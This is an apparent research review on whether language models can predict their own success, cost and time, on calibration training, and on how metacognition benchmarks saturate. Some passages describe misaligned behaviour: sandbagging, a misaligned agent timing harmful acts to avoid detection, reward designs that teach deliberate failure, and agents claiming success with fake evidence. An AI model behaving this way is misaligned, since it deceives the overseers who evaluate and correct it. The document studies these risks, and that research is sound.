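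Barkan and colleagues chose the contracts so that each model could solve half of them. They took 271 problems that all the original models had solved and 193 that all had failed, then built one nine-contract sequence for every possible order of solvable and unsolvable contracts, which gave 2⁹ = 512 sequences. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out later, so they replaced the problems on which these two models' results differed from the original group's.

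If a model accepts a share a of the solvable contracts and a share b of the unsolvable ones, its expected profit per contract is

½a − ½b

Accepting everything makes both shares 1, so the gains and losses cancel and the average profit is zero. Declining everything also earns zero. A model with perfect foresight would accept every solvable contract and no others, earning $0.50 per contract, or $4.50 per sequence.

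A model can earn more without getting better at telling solvable contracts from unsolvable ones. Suppose its confidence scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for each kind of contract, with centres one standard deviation apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.76. With a very low threshold, the model accepts 98% of the solvable contracts and 84% of the unsolvable ones, and earns about $0.07 per contract. If it raises the threshold to the midpoint between the two centres, it accepts 69% of the solvable contracts and 31% of the unsolvable ones, and earns $0.19 per contract with the same AUROC.

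Claude Sonnet 3.5 improved in this way. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers, and its profit rose although its AUROC did not. GPT-4.1 barely changed its forecasts or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, mainly by accepting fewer contracts. On the ninth contract, every model's average forecast of its own success was still above 50%, even though it could complete only half of the contracts.

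The researchers' choice of contracts limits what this experiment can show about self-knowledge. Except for the few replacements, the original models had either all solved or all failed each problem, so a model could have earned the maximum profit just by recognising hard problems. The remaining 676 problems, on which the models' results differed, would have been a better test. The experiment is better evidence about learning from failure, because a model had to lower its confidence or become more cautious to make a profit.

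### Consistent decisions from inflated forecasts

Barkan and colleagues also asked whether the models' choices made sense given their own forecasts. They first fitted a threshold for each model, assuming it accepted contracts when its forecast chance of success was above the threshold and declined them when it was below. The threshold could vary with how much money the model had made so far. For every model, the fitted thresholds matched nearly all of its decisions.

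They then used the thresholds to estimate how much each model valued money. At the threshold p, a rational agent with wealth w is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

where u is the value it places on an amount of money. Suppose a model with no profit so far accepts only above 80%. If u(0) is 0 and u(1) is 1, then 0.8 + 0.2 × u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) is −4. Losing a dollar counts four times as much for this model as gaining one. An agent that cared only about average profit would have a threshold of 50%.

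All the models were risk-averse, which explains why a small drop in their forecasts could sharply reduce the number of contracts they accepted. Their risk aversion also partly offset their overconfidence. If a model's forecasts are 30 percentage points too high, a forecast of 80% means a true chance of 50%, so 80% is the right threshold for accepting a contract.

Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions were approximately rational but poor because the forecasts were inflated. The consistent thresholds are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The models gave their forecast and their decision in the same reply, which encourages the two to agree. The researchers also tested the thresholds on the same decisions they had used to fit them, and a model that accepted every contract would have fitted perfectly. The estimates of value add little evidence, since any thresholds between 0%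 and 100% imply that more money is better.

The penalty was also always $1, so a model that keeps to one threshold in this experiment might not raise it when the penalty rises. The models that Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested mostly did not raise theirs, as the previous section describes, so the two results are compatible.

### Forecasts during a task

The third experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems reported by users of open-source software. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command or a test. After every call it estimated its chance of eventually solving the task, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its work. Barkan and colleagues tested five OpenAI models and five Claude models. This time they included some with reasoning switched on, because no model could finish such a task in its hidden reasoning.

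The researchers expected forecasts to improve as the models learned more about each task, but most models' forecasts did not. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved their AUROC. Their confidence then rose more slowly on tasks they went on to fail, until their AUROC was lower than at the start. Several of these models made much better final estimates after submitting their work.

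Only four of the ten models distinguished successes from failures significantly better after finishing a task than after their first tool call. The reasoning models did no better than the others, so switching off reasoning in the first two experiments may not be the main reason for the poor forecasts there.

Barkan and colleagues had no human baseline, so their results can't show whether programmers would have forecast their own success better. On other tasks, such as trivia and identifying drawings, Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* reports that people and four language models were all overconfident before starting, but that only the people seemed able to adjust their expectations afterwards. The models that Barkan and colleagues tested are also out of date, the newest being GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

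Kaddour and colleagues ran a similar experiment on slightly newer models, using 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A second agent built on the same model made the forecasts. It could read the code and the first agent's work but could not run anything. The table shows the average forecast at each stage, with its AUROC in brackets.

| Stage | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
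| Before starting | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| A quarter of the way | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| Halfway | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| Three-quarters of the way | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After finishing | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

The forecasts the models made before starting a task had Brier scores of 0.33 for GPT, 0.77 for Gemini and 0.34 for Claude. All three did worse than a constant forecast equal to the model's actual success rate, which would have scored 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20 respectively.

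Forecasts fell during the task, but they fell about as much on tasks the agent would solve as on those it would fail. A user who stopped the agent when its forecast dropped would therefore have stopped successful runs as well as failing ones. Forecasts jumped up again once the agent could review a finished solution. Discrimination was slightly better before the task than after it for all three models, though with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance.

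Confidence fell during the work in this experiment, whereas the Sonnet models' confidence rose in the one by Barkan and colleagues. This may be because the Sonnet models were judging their own unfinished work, while Kaddour and colleagues gave a separate agent a partial record and asked it to look for signs of confusion. After the task, telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 percentage points. GPT's estimates fell by almost the same amount on successes and failures, so the instruction made it more pessimistic but no better at telling them apart.

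### Hard tasks and bad attempts

A forecast made partway through a task could show that the task is too hard for the agent, or that this particular attempt is going badly. Recognizing a bad attempt is useful because results vary so much between attempts. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit on 47 tasks in at least one of five runs, but on only nine of those tasks in all five. On the other 38, an agent that noticed a bad attempt could start again and might succeed.

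If a forecast made during an attempt reflects only the task's difficulty, it could have been made before the attempt began. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) points out that stopping a coding agent after 20,000 tokens on the basis of such a forecast is worse than screening out the task at the start, because the user has already paid for those tokens. To test whether forecasts also reflect how an attempt is going, a tester can compare them only between successful and failed attempts at the same task, which holds difficulty constant.

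Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to forecast at every step whether it would eventually succeed. In a simulated household, training reduced its expected calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent could recognise, from its first step, tasks it would fail, but it had more trouble telling good attempts at the same task from bad ones.

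Hathidara also showed that forecasts made during a task can look better than they are. Failed runs often go on longer, so a late step is more likely to belong to a failure. In recorded runs from three environments, a formula using only the step number and the length of the model's output had AUROCs of 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80. The trained model's forecasts had AUROCs of 0.68, 0.72 and 0.85, higher than the formula's only in the third environment. Barkan and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing forecasts made after the same number of tool calls.

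### Stopping a run that is failing

Agents often keep working after they have lost any chance of success. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports that coding agents do this and that 26% of failed runs contained claims of success backed by fake evidence. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two research agents repeatedly gave their own projects negative reviews, but neither abandoned its approach and started again. These agents had to produce a paper, which may have discouraged them from stopping.

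In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much an agent's forecasts could save. They recorded runs by five models on puzzles, information searches, software problems and warehouse management. They showed each model its own run up to each turn and asked how much more of its budget it would need, or whether success was now impossible. Asking after the runs had finished kept the resources used for forecasting separate from those used for the task.

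Stopping each run at the first "impossible" would have saved between 28% (Claude Opus 4.7) and 64% (GPT-5.2 Instant) of the tokens spent on failed runs. It would also have stopped some runs that were going to succeed, lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at $2 each and half of them fail. Halving the cost of the failures saves $50. If the rule also loses three successes, it pays off only when each success is worth less than about $17.

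The savings could have been larger if the models had warned of failure earlier and more often. After using 60% of the budget, the models still rated more than 70% of the failing runs as feasible. Opus gave no warning in 107 of its 169 failed runs.

Some failures may be impossible to predict early in a task. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tracked measures of uncertainty through long research tasks and concluded that early uncertainty cannot predict failure. An agent may switch to a different line of inquiry halfway through, so its confidence in the first one is weak evidence of whether its final answer will be right.

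### Forecasting cost and time

An agent can also forecast how many tokens or minutes a task will take. This helps a user decide whether to start, and the forecast is easy to check. Bai and colleagues let eight models inspect the software for each of 500 coding tasks and then estimate their own token use. The correlation between forecast and actual use was at most 0.39, and every model's forecasts were too low overall. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens on forecasting as on doing the task, while GPT-5.2 used less than 6% as many on forecasting as on the task.

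Token use is hard to predict partly because it can vary by a factor of up to 30 between runs of the same task. A range is therefore more informative than a single number, but the agents' ranges were too narrow. Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) found in *TokenCast* that GPT-5.4's ranges, which should have contained the true figure 90% of the time, did so 52.7% of the time. Ranges from a separate program trained on past runs contained it 82.0% of the time.

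Before a task began, GPT-5.4's single-number forecasts on SWE-bench Verified were off by an average of 152,000 tokens, nearly as good as the trained program's 144,000. During the task, the average error fell to 126,000 tokens for GPT-5.4 and 80,000 for the program, so GPT-5.4 made much less use of what had happened during the run.

In the most recent work, *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents how many minutes they would need for each of 222 tasks, then measured how long the agents took in separate runs.

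| | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Median actual time | 13 minutes | 10 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Forecasts that were too high | 63% | 66% | 83% |
| Typical error, as a multiple | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.8 |

The forecasts rose roughly in proportion to the actual times, so the agents could tell long tasks from short ones. Sol's forecasts were about three times too high on average, and dividing them by three would remove much of the error. Forecasting how long a task will take is a different skill from keeping to a set time. When the researchers told Astra how long to work, its working time was typically off by a factor of only 1.18.

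Agents overestimated how long they would take but underestimated how many tokens they would use. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) also found time estimates four to seven times too long, and suggests that models know about durations from their training text but have no experience of their own speed. Text written by people mostly describes how long tasks take people. It rarely describes how many times an agent will reread its own work, which could explain the low token forecasts, although no single study has tested both explanations.

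### Safety benefits and risks

An agent that predicts its failures accurately can decline a task, ask for help or stop before it does damage. Barkan and colleagues point out that the same ability could make an agent more dangerous if someone misuses it or if it is misaligned (pursues goals its developers did not intend). If a failed attempt at something harmful would get the agent caught, an agent that can predict the failure can wait for a better opportunity, while an overconfident one is more likely to act too soon.

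Poor calibration also makes it harder for a model to hit a target score when sandbagging, which means deliberately scoring below its true ability on a test. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 problems but believes it can solve 90, and it wants to score 50%. It tries its best on 50 of the 90 and deliberately fails the other 50 problems on the test. If it can't tell which of the 90 it will solve, it gets about 33 right instead of 50. Barkan and colleagues expect current models to miss by enough for testers to notice, but warn that calibration could improve quickly.

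The experiments used ordinary programming tasks, so they don't measure how well a model would judge its chances of doing something harmful. They also tested models that had been told to forecast carefully, whereas a deceptive model might not report its true forecast. A high score on a metacognition benchmark could therefore be a reason both to trust an agent's warnings more and to monitor its actions more closely.

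A user can get some of these benefits without relying on the agent's self-knowledge, either by keeping a record of the agent's past results or by training a separate program to forecast its failures and costs, as Ouyang and colleagues did for token use. A misaligned agent acting in secret, however, would usually have to rely on its own forecasts.

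## Whether self-prediction improves with ability or training

Results are mixed on whether newer and more capable models have better metacognition. Ackerman found increasingly strong evidence that models released since early 2024 use their own confidence when making choices. Barkan and colleagues found that newer and larger models were generally no better at ranking the tasks they would pass above those they would fail, though Claude models did improve. In MetaLoop, accuracy did not predict metacognitive ability.

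All three findings could be right, because the studies measured different things. Ackerman tested whether models' choices followed their uncertainty about science and trivia questions, while Barkan and colleagues scored models' predictions of whether they would solve programming problems. A model could get better at acting on its uncertainty about facts without getting better at predicting bugs in its code.

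The samples were also small. MetaLoop covered 12 models, so an observed correlation of zero between accuracy and metacognition is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.57 to 0.57. A sample that includes very weak models may also show a trend that does not exist among the strongest ones.

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* covers the most models, 33, which Cacioli tested in March and April 2026. Each model answered up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and stated its confidence from 0 to 100 in the same reply. AUROC ranged from 0.50 for Gemma 3 1B, which answered only 39% correctly, to 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6, which answered 95% correctly. But GPT-5.4 scored only 0.65, well below OpenAI's less capable open models gpt-oss-20b (0.79) and gpt-oss-120b (0.80). An earlier version of the atlas gave gpt-oss-120b a score of 0.53, because Cacioli's software had recorded a confidence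 of 50 for 980 replies in which it could not find a number.

The method of measuring confidence can also change which models look best. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept nearly all its wrong answers in Cacioli's earlier battery of keep-or-withdraw choices, but in the atlas its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.77. The choices of three Gemma 3 models, by contrast, carried some information about their mistakes, but their stated confidence had AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.57. A study could therefore find a trend across models that doesn't appear in a study using a different format.

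### Better monitoring or fewer confident mistakes

A newer model can have a higher AUROC than its predecessor without being any better at judging its own answers. Suppose the older model gives 95% confidence to half of its wrong answers and 60% to the other half. If the newer model corrects only the first half and its confidence scores stay the same, all its remaining wrong answers have 60% confidence, so AUROC rises.

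To separate the two explanations, Cacioli checked how a newer model did on the questions that an older model had answered wrongly with at least 70% confidence.

| Older and newer model | AUROC | Confident mistakes by the older model | Share the newer model corrected | Change in confidence on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 to 0.77 | 321 | 83% | −2.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5 | 0.71 to 0.80 | 80 | 35% | −7.9 points |
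| Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.7 | 0.80 to 0.79 | 66 | 38% | +0.2 points |

The newer Gemma improved mainly by correcting its predecessor's mistakes. On 32 questions that only the newer version got wrong, its average confidence was still 91%. Opus 4.5 corrected far fewer of its predecessor's mistakes but was less confident in the ones it repeated, which Cacioli interprets as better monitoring.

However, Opus 4.5 also lowered its confidence by about eight points on the mistakes it had corrected. On these 80 questions, it was slightly more confident in its wrong answers (81%) than in its right ones (78%). It seems to have become better at recognising hard questions, but not at telling which of them it would get wrong. AUROC then stayed flat from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7, while accuracy continued to rise.

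### Differences within a single model

An overall score can hide subjects in which a model's confidence is uninformative. Cacioli divided the MMLU questions into six groups of 250. The average AUROC across the 33 models was 0.75 for applied and professional subjects, 0.66 for both natural science and formal reasoning, and about 0.70 for the other three groups.

Differences in accuracy do not explain this order. The models were least accurate on the professional questions (83%), where their monitoring was best, and most accurate on the humanities (92%). When Cacioli repeatedly resampled the questions, the professional group ranked first every time. But subjects within a group were no more alike in AUROC than subjects from different groups, so the result may depend on which subjects MMLU includes and how Cacioli grouped them.

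The atlas is much less reliable as a guide to any one model's strengths. When Cacioli split the questions into random halves, the models' overall AUROCs in the two halves correlated at 0.87, but the pattern across subjects within a model correlated at only 0.16. Half of the AUROCs for a single model in a single subject group were based on 20 or fewer mistakes. The large gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on professional subjects (0.89) and natural science (0.49) does look real, because the confidence intervals were far apart. A chemist who saw only the model's overall score of 0.71 would not know that its confidence was no better than chance at separating right from wrong answers in natural science.

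Oliveira (2026), in *The Metacognitive Probe*, gave eight models five short tasks to look for similar gaps. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score on one task, 88 out of 100, because its confidence rose and fell with its accuracy over 24 questions. It had the worst score on another, 41. On that task, it answered 12 factual questions, giving 100% confidence on 11 and 95% on the other, but four of its answers were marked wrong. A system that sent answers to a person when confidence was below 80% would have caught none of those four.

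The 47-point gap between the two scores is weaker evidence than it seems. The second task deducts up to 30 points when a model gives nearly the same confidence every time, and Oliveira set the thresholds for this penalty after seeing the results. The marking program also marked at least one correct answer wrong, rejecting Flash's answer naming the winners of the 1998 Nobel Prize in Physics over a middle initial.

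For reliability, Oliveira had also required 90% agreement among raters and a minimum Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Four of the five tasks fell short on alpha, and the fifth reached only 83% agreement, so none met both standards. Two of the tasks ask a model to find errors in someone else's reasoning, which does not test self-prediction.

### Knowing which past events a model knows

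Another kind of self-knowledge matters when people test AI forecasters on past events. A model may remember last year's share prices rather than predict them, so testers sometimes ask it which outcomes it already knows. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used FinDendro to check models' claims about what they know. The benchmark contains 2,226 dated facts about US economic statistics, share prices and interest-rate decisions from 1999 to 2026.

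Each model first had to choose the correct value from three or four options. A separate question listed every value twice, once with "I know this value" and once as a guess. Many economic figures barely change from month to month, so Qian and colleagues measured accuracy only on 1,340 facts where repeating the previous month's figure would give the wrong answer or where they could correct for the most common outcome. Guessing would score about 27%.

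| Model | Accuracy | Facts it claimed to know | Accuracy when it claimed to know | Accuracy when it said it did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

The most accurate models claimed too little knowledge, and the least accurate claimed too much. GPT-5's caution doesn't necessarily indicate poor monitoring, because someone with a 61% chance of picking the right share price from four options could honestly say they don't know it. The question didn't define how sure a model had to be to "know" a fact, so the last two columns are more informative than the second. They show that GPT-5's claims separated the facts it knew well from the others, while the Qwen models' claims barely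 did.

GPT-5, the most accurate model, was not clearly the best at predicting which facts it would get right. Models can easily say they don't know facts from after their training, so Qian and colleagues also compared facts from the same period. In that comparison, GPT-4o was 39 points more accurate on facts it claimed to know than on facts it said it didn't know, while the gap for GPT-5 was 18 points. GPT-5's gap may be smaller partly because it got so many facts from its training period right, which left less room for a difference.

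Some of the models' claims to know a fact seemed to depend more on their beliefs about their training dates than on their memory. Llama's accuracy fell to the level of guessing on facts from after mid-2021, but it still claimed to know facts from the next seven quarters. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as if it were an earlier date, the share of facts it said it already knew fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. A tester who relied on its claims would have mistaken nearly all of those memories for forecasts.

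### Underestimating general ability

A model can also be wrong about how capable it is overall. In quick experiments for *LLMs don't know who they are* (December 2026), Variengien asked models to estimate their scores on the Epoch Capability Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Recent models underestimated their scores. Claude Fable 5.2, a leading model, and Claude Haiku 5.5, a much smaller one, placed themselves at about the same level.

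Variengien then gave the models web access and let them write and run code to test their own abilities, but they barely changed their estimates. Most of the revisions came from models working out when their training data ended and concluding that they must have been released after that date. Variengien suggests that models may base their self-estimates on descriptions of older models in their training text rather than on the hard tasks they solved during training.

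A model can underestimate its general ability and still be overconfident about single tasks, as described in earlier sections. Suppose a new model solves 50% of a set of coding tasks and an older model solves 30%. If the new model assumes it is only as good as the old one, it underestimates its general ability. If it also assumes the old model would solve 80% of the tasks, it will forecast 80% for itself and be overconfident by 30 percentage points, because it underestimates how hard the tasks are.

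The choice of tasks can also make the same model look overconfident or underconfident. A model that always predicts a 75% chance of success is overconfident on contracts chosen so that it fails half of them, but underconfident on school mathematics that it nearly always gets right. Testers often choose hard tasks because they need enough failures to score the forecasts.

Correcting either error on average would not enable a model to predict which tasks it will fail. To teach that skill, developers have tried training a model on records of its own successes and failures.

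### Training models to predict their accuracy

Yax and colleagues trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. The models made each prediction before answering, and answered without written reasoning. The researchers read a model's expected accuracy from the probability it gave to the right option instead of sampling repeated answers.

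Yax and colleagues attached an extra output to each model to produce the forecast, as Kadavath and colleagues had done for P(IK). They then trained this output and part of the network to reduce the squared difference between the forecast and the expected accuracy. The trained network could no longer answer questions, so the original version supplied the answers. They tested the forecasts on whole topics, such as ophthalmology, that they had kept out of the training.

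The correlation between the models' forecasts and their expected accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after it. Some of this gain may come from a change in method, since the earlier forecasts were stated in words and the later ones were read from an extra output.

The researchers then examined what the models had learned, by comparing the trained forecasts with a second quantity, the consistency of the model's answers:

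Consistency = 1 − H / ln M, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here M is the number of options and pᵢ is the probability the model gives to option i. Consistency is 1 if the model always chooses the same option and 0 if it chooses among them at random. The formula does not mention which option is right, so consistency and accuracy can be very different. These are four possible cases for a question with four options:

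| Probabilities the model gives to the options | Expected accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97% to the right one, 1% to each of the others | 97% | 0.88 |
| 97% to a wrong one, 1% to each of the others | 1% | 0.88 |
| 50% to the right one, 50% to a wrong one | 50% | 0.50 |
| 25% to each | 25% | 0 |

A forecast based on consistency works well when a model's wrong answers vary between samples, but poorly when the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. It rates a question the model nearly always gets wrong in the same way as safer than one the model gets right half the time. If a model has learned a false fact as firmly as a true one, both may produce the same internal signal, in which case nothing inside the model marks the false one as an error.

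On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained forecasts had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with expected accuracy. The forecasts were far too high on many questions that the model nearly always got wrong, and they never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing. On arithmetic, the forecasts correlated more strongly with expected accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). Across the ten models, forecasts were generally closer to consistency in science and medicine and closer to accuracy in arithmetic.

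Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how similar the test questions were to the training questions. The arithmetic test used calculations at difficulties between those the models had trained on, while the medical and scientific tests used new topics. To check this, they tested every trained model on all the question sets. Models trained on arithmetic predicted their accuracy well on arithmetic, but their forecasts followed consistency in science and medicine. Models trained on science or medicine followed consistency everywhere. Across 38,581 test questions, forecasts were also closer to consistency when the questions were further from the training questions (a correlation of 0.49).

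The models' predictions about themselves tracked the consistency of their answers early in training and their actual accuracy later. Yax and colleagues compare the later skill to that of an outside observer who sees how well a model does on certain topics and applies this record to similar questions. A high score on questions close to the training data may therefore reflect a memorised record of past performance. On new topics, the model again relies on consistency, which cannot reveal the mistakes it makes most consistently.

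Consistency also becomes a better sign of correctness as a model becomes more capable, because more of its consistent answers are right. Self-prediction could therefore improve from one generation to the next without any change in how models judge themselves. A strong model would still have trouble detecting the few errors it makes every time.

The study covers only small models and questions answered without reasoning. A model that can reason might catch some of its consistent mistakes by solving the problem a second way.

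### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to a reward. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and a wrong answer is not penalized, so this reward does not encourage the model to express doubt.

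Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and then its confidence q, and subtracted the Brier score from the usual reward:

Reward = y − (q − y)²

As before, y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when the model states its true chance of success. The first term then rewards the model for choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right receives an average reward of 0.49, compared with 0.16 for an answer with a 40% chance.

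Without the reward for accuracy, the model would do best by failing on purpose. An honest 70% forecast would incur an average Brier penalty of 0.21, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would incur none. Combining the accuracy reward with the logarithmic score instead of the Brier score can still favor deliberate failure. At a 50% chance of success, an honest attempt would earn an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, less than the zero for a deliberate failure.

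In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) derive general conditions under which a reward does not encourage a model to fail on purpose. The confidence scoring must be proper, and when confidence is near zero, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. If the Brier term has weight k, those two rewards are 1 − k and 0, so k cannot be more than 1. With a weight of 2, a model with a 40% chance of success would expect −0.08 from an honest attempt, so it would do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with no confidence, which earns 0. Tan and colleagues report that, in realistic datasets, models trained with rewards that broke these conditions learned to fail some questions on purpose, while models trained with rewards that met them resisted doing so.

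Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the necessary paragraphs. They then tested it on these questions and on six other datasets.

| | Before training | Usual reward | Reward with Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **HotpotQA** | | | |
| Accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
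| AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| **Six other sets** | | | |
| Accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

With the usual reward, the model's calibration error on HotpotQA equalled its share of wrong answers, 37%, and its AUROC was 0.50. A model that always claimed to be certain would get the same scores. The new reward removed almost all of the calibration error with little loss of accuracy, but it improved discrimination less. The Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, compared with 0.235 for giving the model's overall accuracy as the confidence in every answer, so the skill score is only about 0.11.

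Changing the reward reduced calibration error more than changing the instructions did. Damani and colleagues told the model trained with the usual reward to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, and its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 even without such an analysis.

Training improved calibration on unfamiliar questions too, but left large errors. When the model gave several incompatible answers to the same question, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%.

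These gains do not show that the model learned to use information available only to it. In a second experiment on mathematics, Damani and colleagues trained a separate model to judge the solutions of the model trained with the usual reward. This outside judge had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.67 for the model trained with the new reward, which judged its own solutions. On other subjects, the judge's AUROC fell to between 0.55 and 0.57, and the self-judging model's fell to 0.60. As in the experiments by Yax and colleagues, a record of past results was most useful on questions similar to those in training.

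The model also stated its confidence after it had reasoned and answered, so the experiment did not train it to forecast its success in advance. A follow-up, *RL-ARC* (2026), extends the method to use confidence stated during reasoning.

Developers can also influence whether a model's remaining errors lean towards overconfidence or underconfidence. Tan and colleagues constructed some rewards that penalise slight overconfidence less than slight underconfidence, and others that do the reverse. In their experiments, models tended to err in the direction penalised less. A developer might prefer underconfidence in a medical system, for example, if a missed error does more harm than an unnecessary check.

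Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does at least sometimes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this applies to confidence too, because a model learns only from the confidence values it gives during training. If it gives 95% confidence on nearly every question, it will rarely have the chance to learn that 40% would have earned a higher reward.

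## Whether such a benchmark can avoid saturating

If developers can train models to predict their own failures, scores on metacognition benchmarks will rise, and a benchmark that distinguishes between today's models may not distinguish between the next ones. Many accuracy benchmarks have already saturated in this way. Some designers argue that a metacognition benchmark can avoid saturating.

### Three meanings of saturation

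People call a benchmark saturated when scores are close to the maximum, when the questions have leaked into training data so that models can answer from memory, or when the best models score too similarly to tell apart. These problems often occur together, but they can occur separately. Two models that score 97% and 98% on 100,000 questions are both near the maximum, yet the difference is far too large to be chance. Five models that each solve three of 100 very hard problems are far from the maximum, but the test can't rank them. A leak can even create a misleading difference in scores if only one developer's training data contains the questions.

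Below, "saturation" means that a benchmark no longer shows differences between models, which is the loss that matters most to someone comparing them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition but adds that the top models must be close to the highest achievable score. If the top models are indistinguishable but score low, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated, because better models might still get different scores. In practice, the paper's index doesn't distinguish the two cases, since it uses the best score so far as the ceiling.

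The index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the statistical error in their scores. By this measure, 29 of 60 text benchmarks had high or very high saturation. That count depends heavily on how the index adjusts for the number of questions. Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. On a 1,000-question test, this makes a gap between 95% and 90% less than one standard error, when it would be more than four if all the questions counted. When they used the full number of questions, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation category, out of five.

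Keeping test questions private made no detectable difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so a benefit could easily have been missed. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of how the index is calculated, since more questions mean less statistical error. Fully computer-generated benchmarks also had low saturation, but they were too new to tell whether that will last.

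### Humanity's First Exam

Stricter scoring can separate models again after their ordinary scores have converged. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind benchmark of 544 easy prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The researchers chose the original prompts in May and June 2026, keeping only those that at least one of five leading models got wrong at least once in four tries.

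By November, the five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single tries, and they scored 100% when one success in repeated tries was enough. When they had to be right on every repeated try and every variant in a family, they averaged 85.8%. Some of this drop comes from requiring repeated success, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, is right four times in a row only 89% of the time.

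The five models were within two points on single tries, but their consistency scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. With 136 families, a 12-point gap is about three standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra first, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon.

This delays saturation but doesn't prevent it, because models can become more consistent too. DeepMind published only about a fifth of the prompts. It also opened a three-week contest with $50,000 in prizes for new tasks that leading models still fail (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

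### The argument that self-prediction is different

Humanity's First Exam has a fixed answer key, so once a model learns all the answers, there is nothing left to measure. In a metacognition benchmark, the correct forecast depends on the model's own results. When a new model solves tasks that its predecessor failed, the old forecasts are wrong for the new model, and it has to make forecasts that match its own results.

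Leaked solutions should also do less harm. A model that has memorised the solution to a task will succeed, so the correct forecast rises to nearly 100%, but the model still has to recognise that it knows the solution. The experiments with dated economic facts described earlier show that models often misjudge what they have memorised. Finally, a tester can keep making tasks harder, because the benchmark only needs tasks whose results are uncertain, even if no model can master them.

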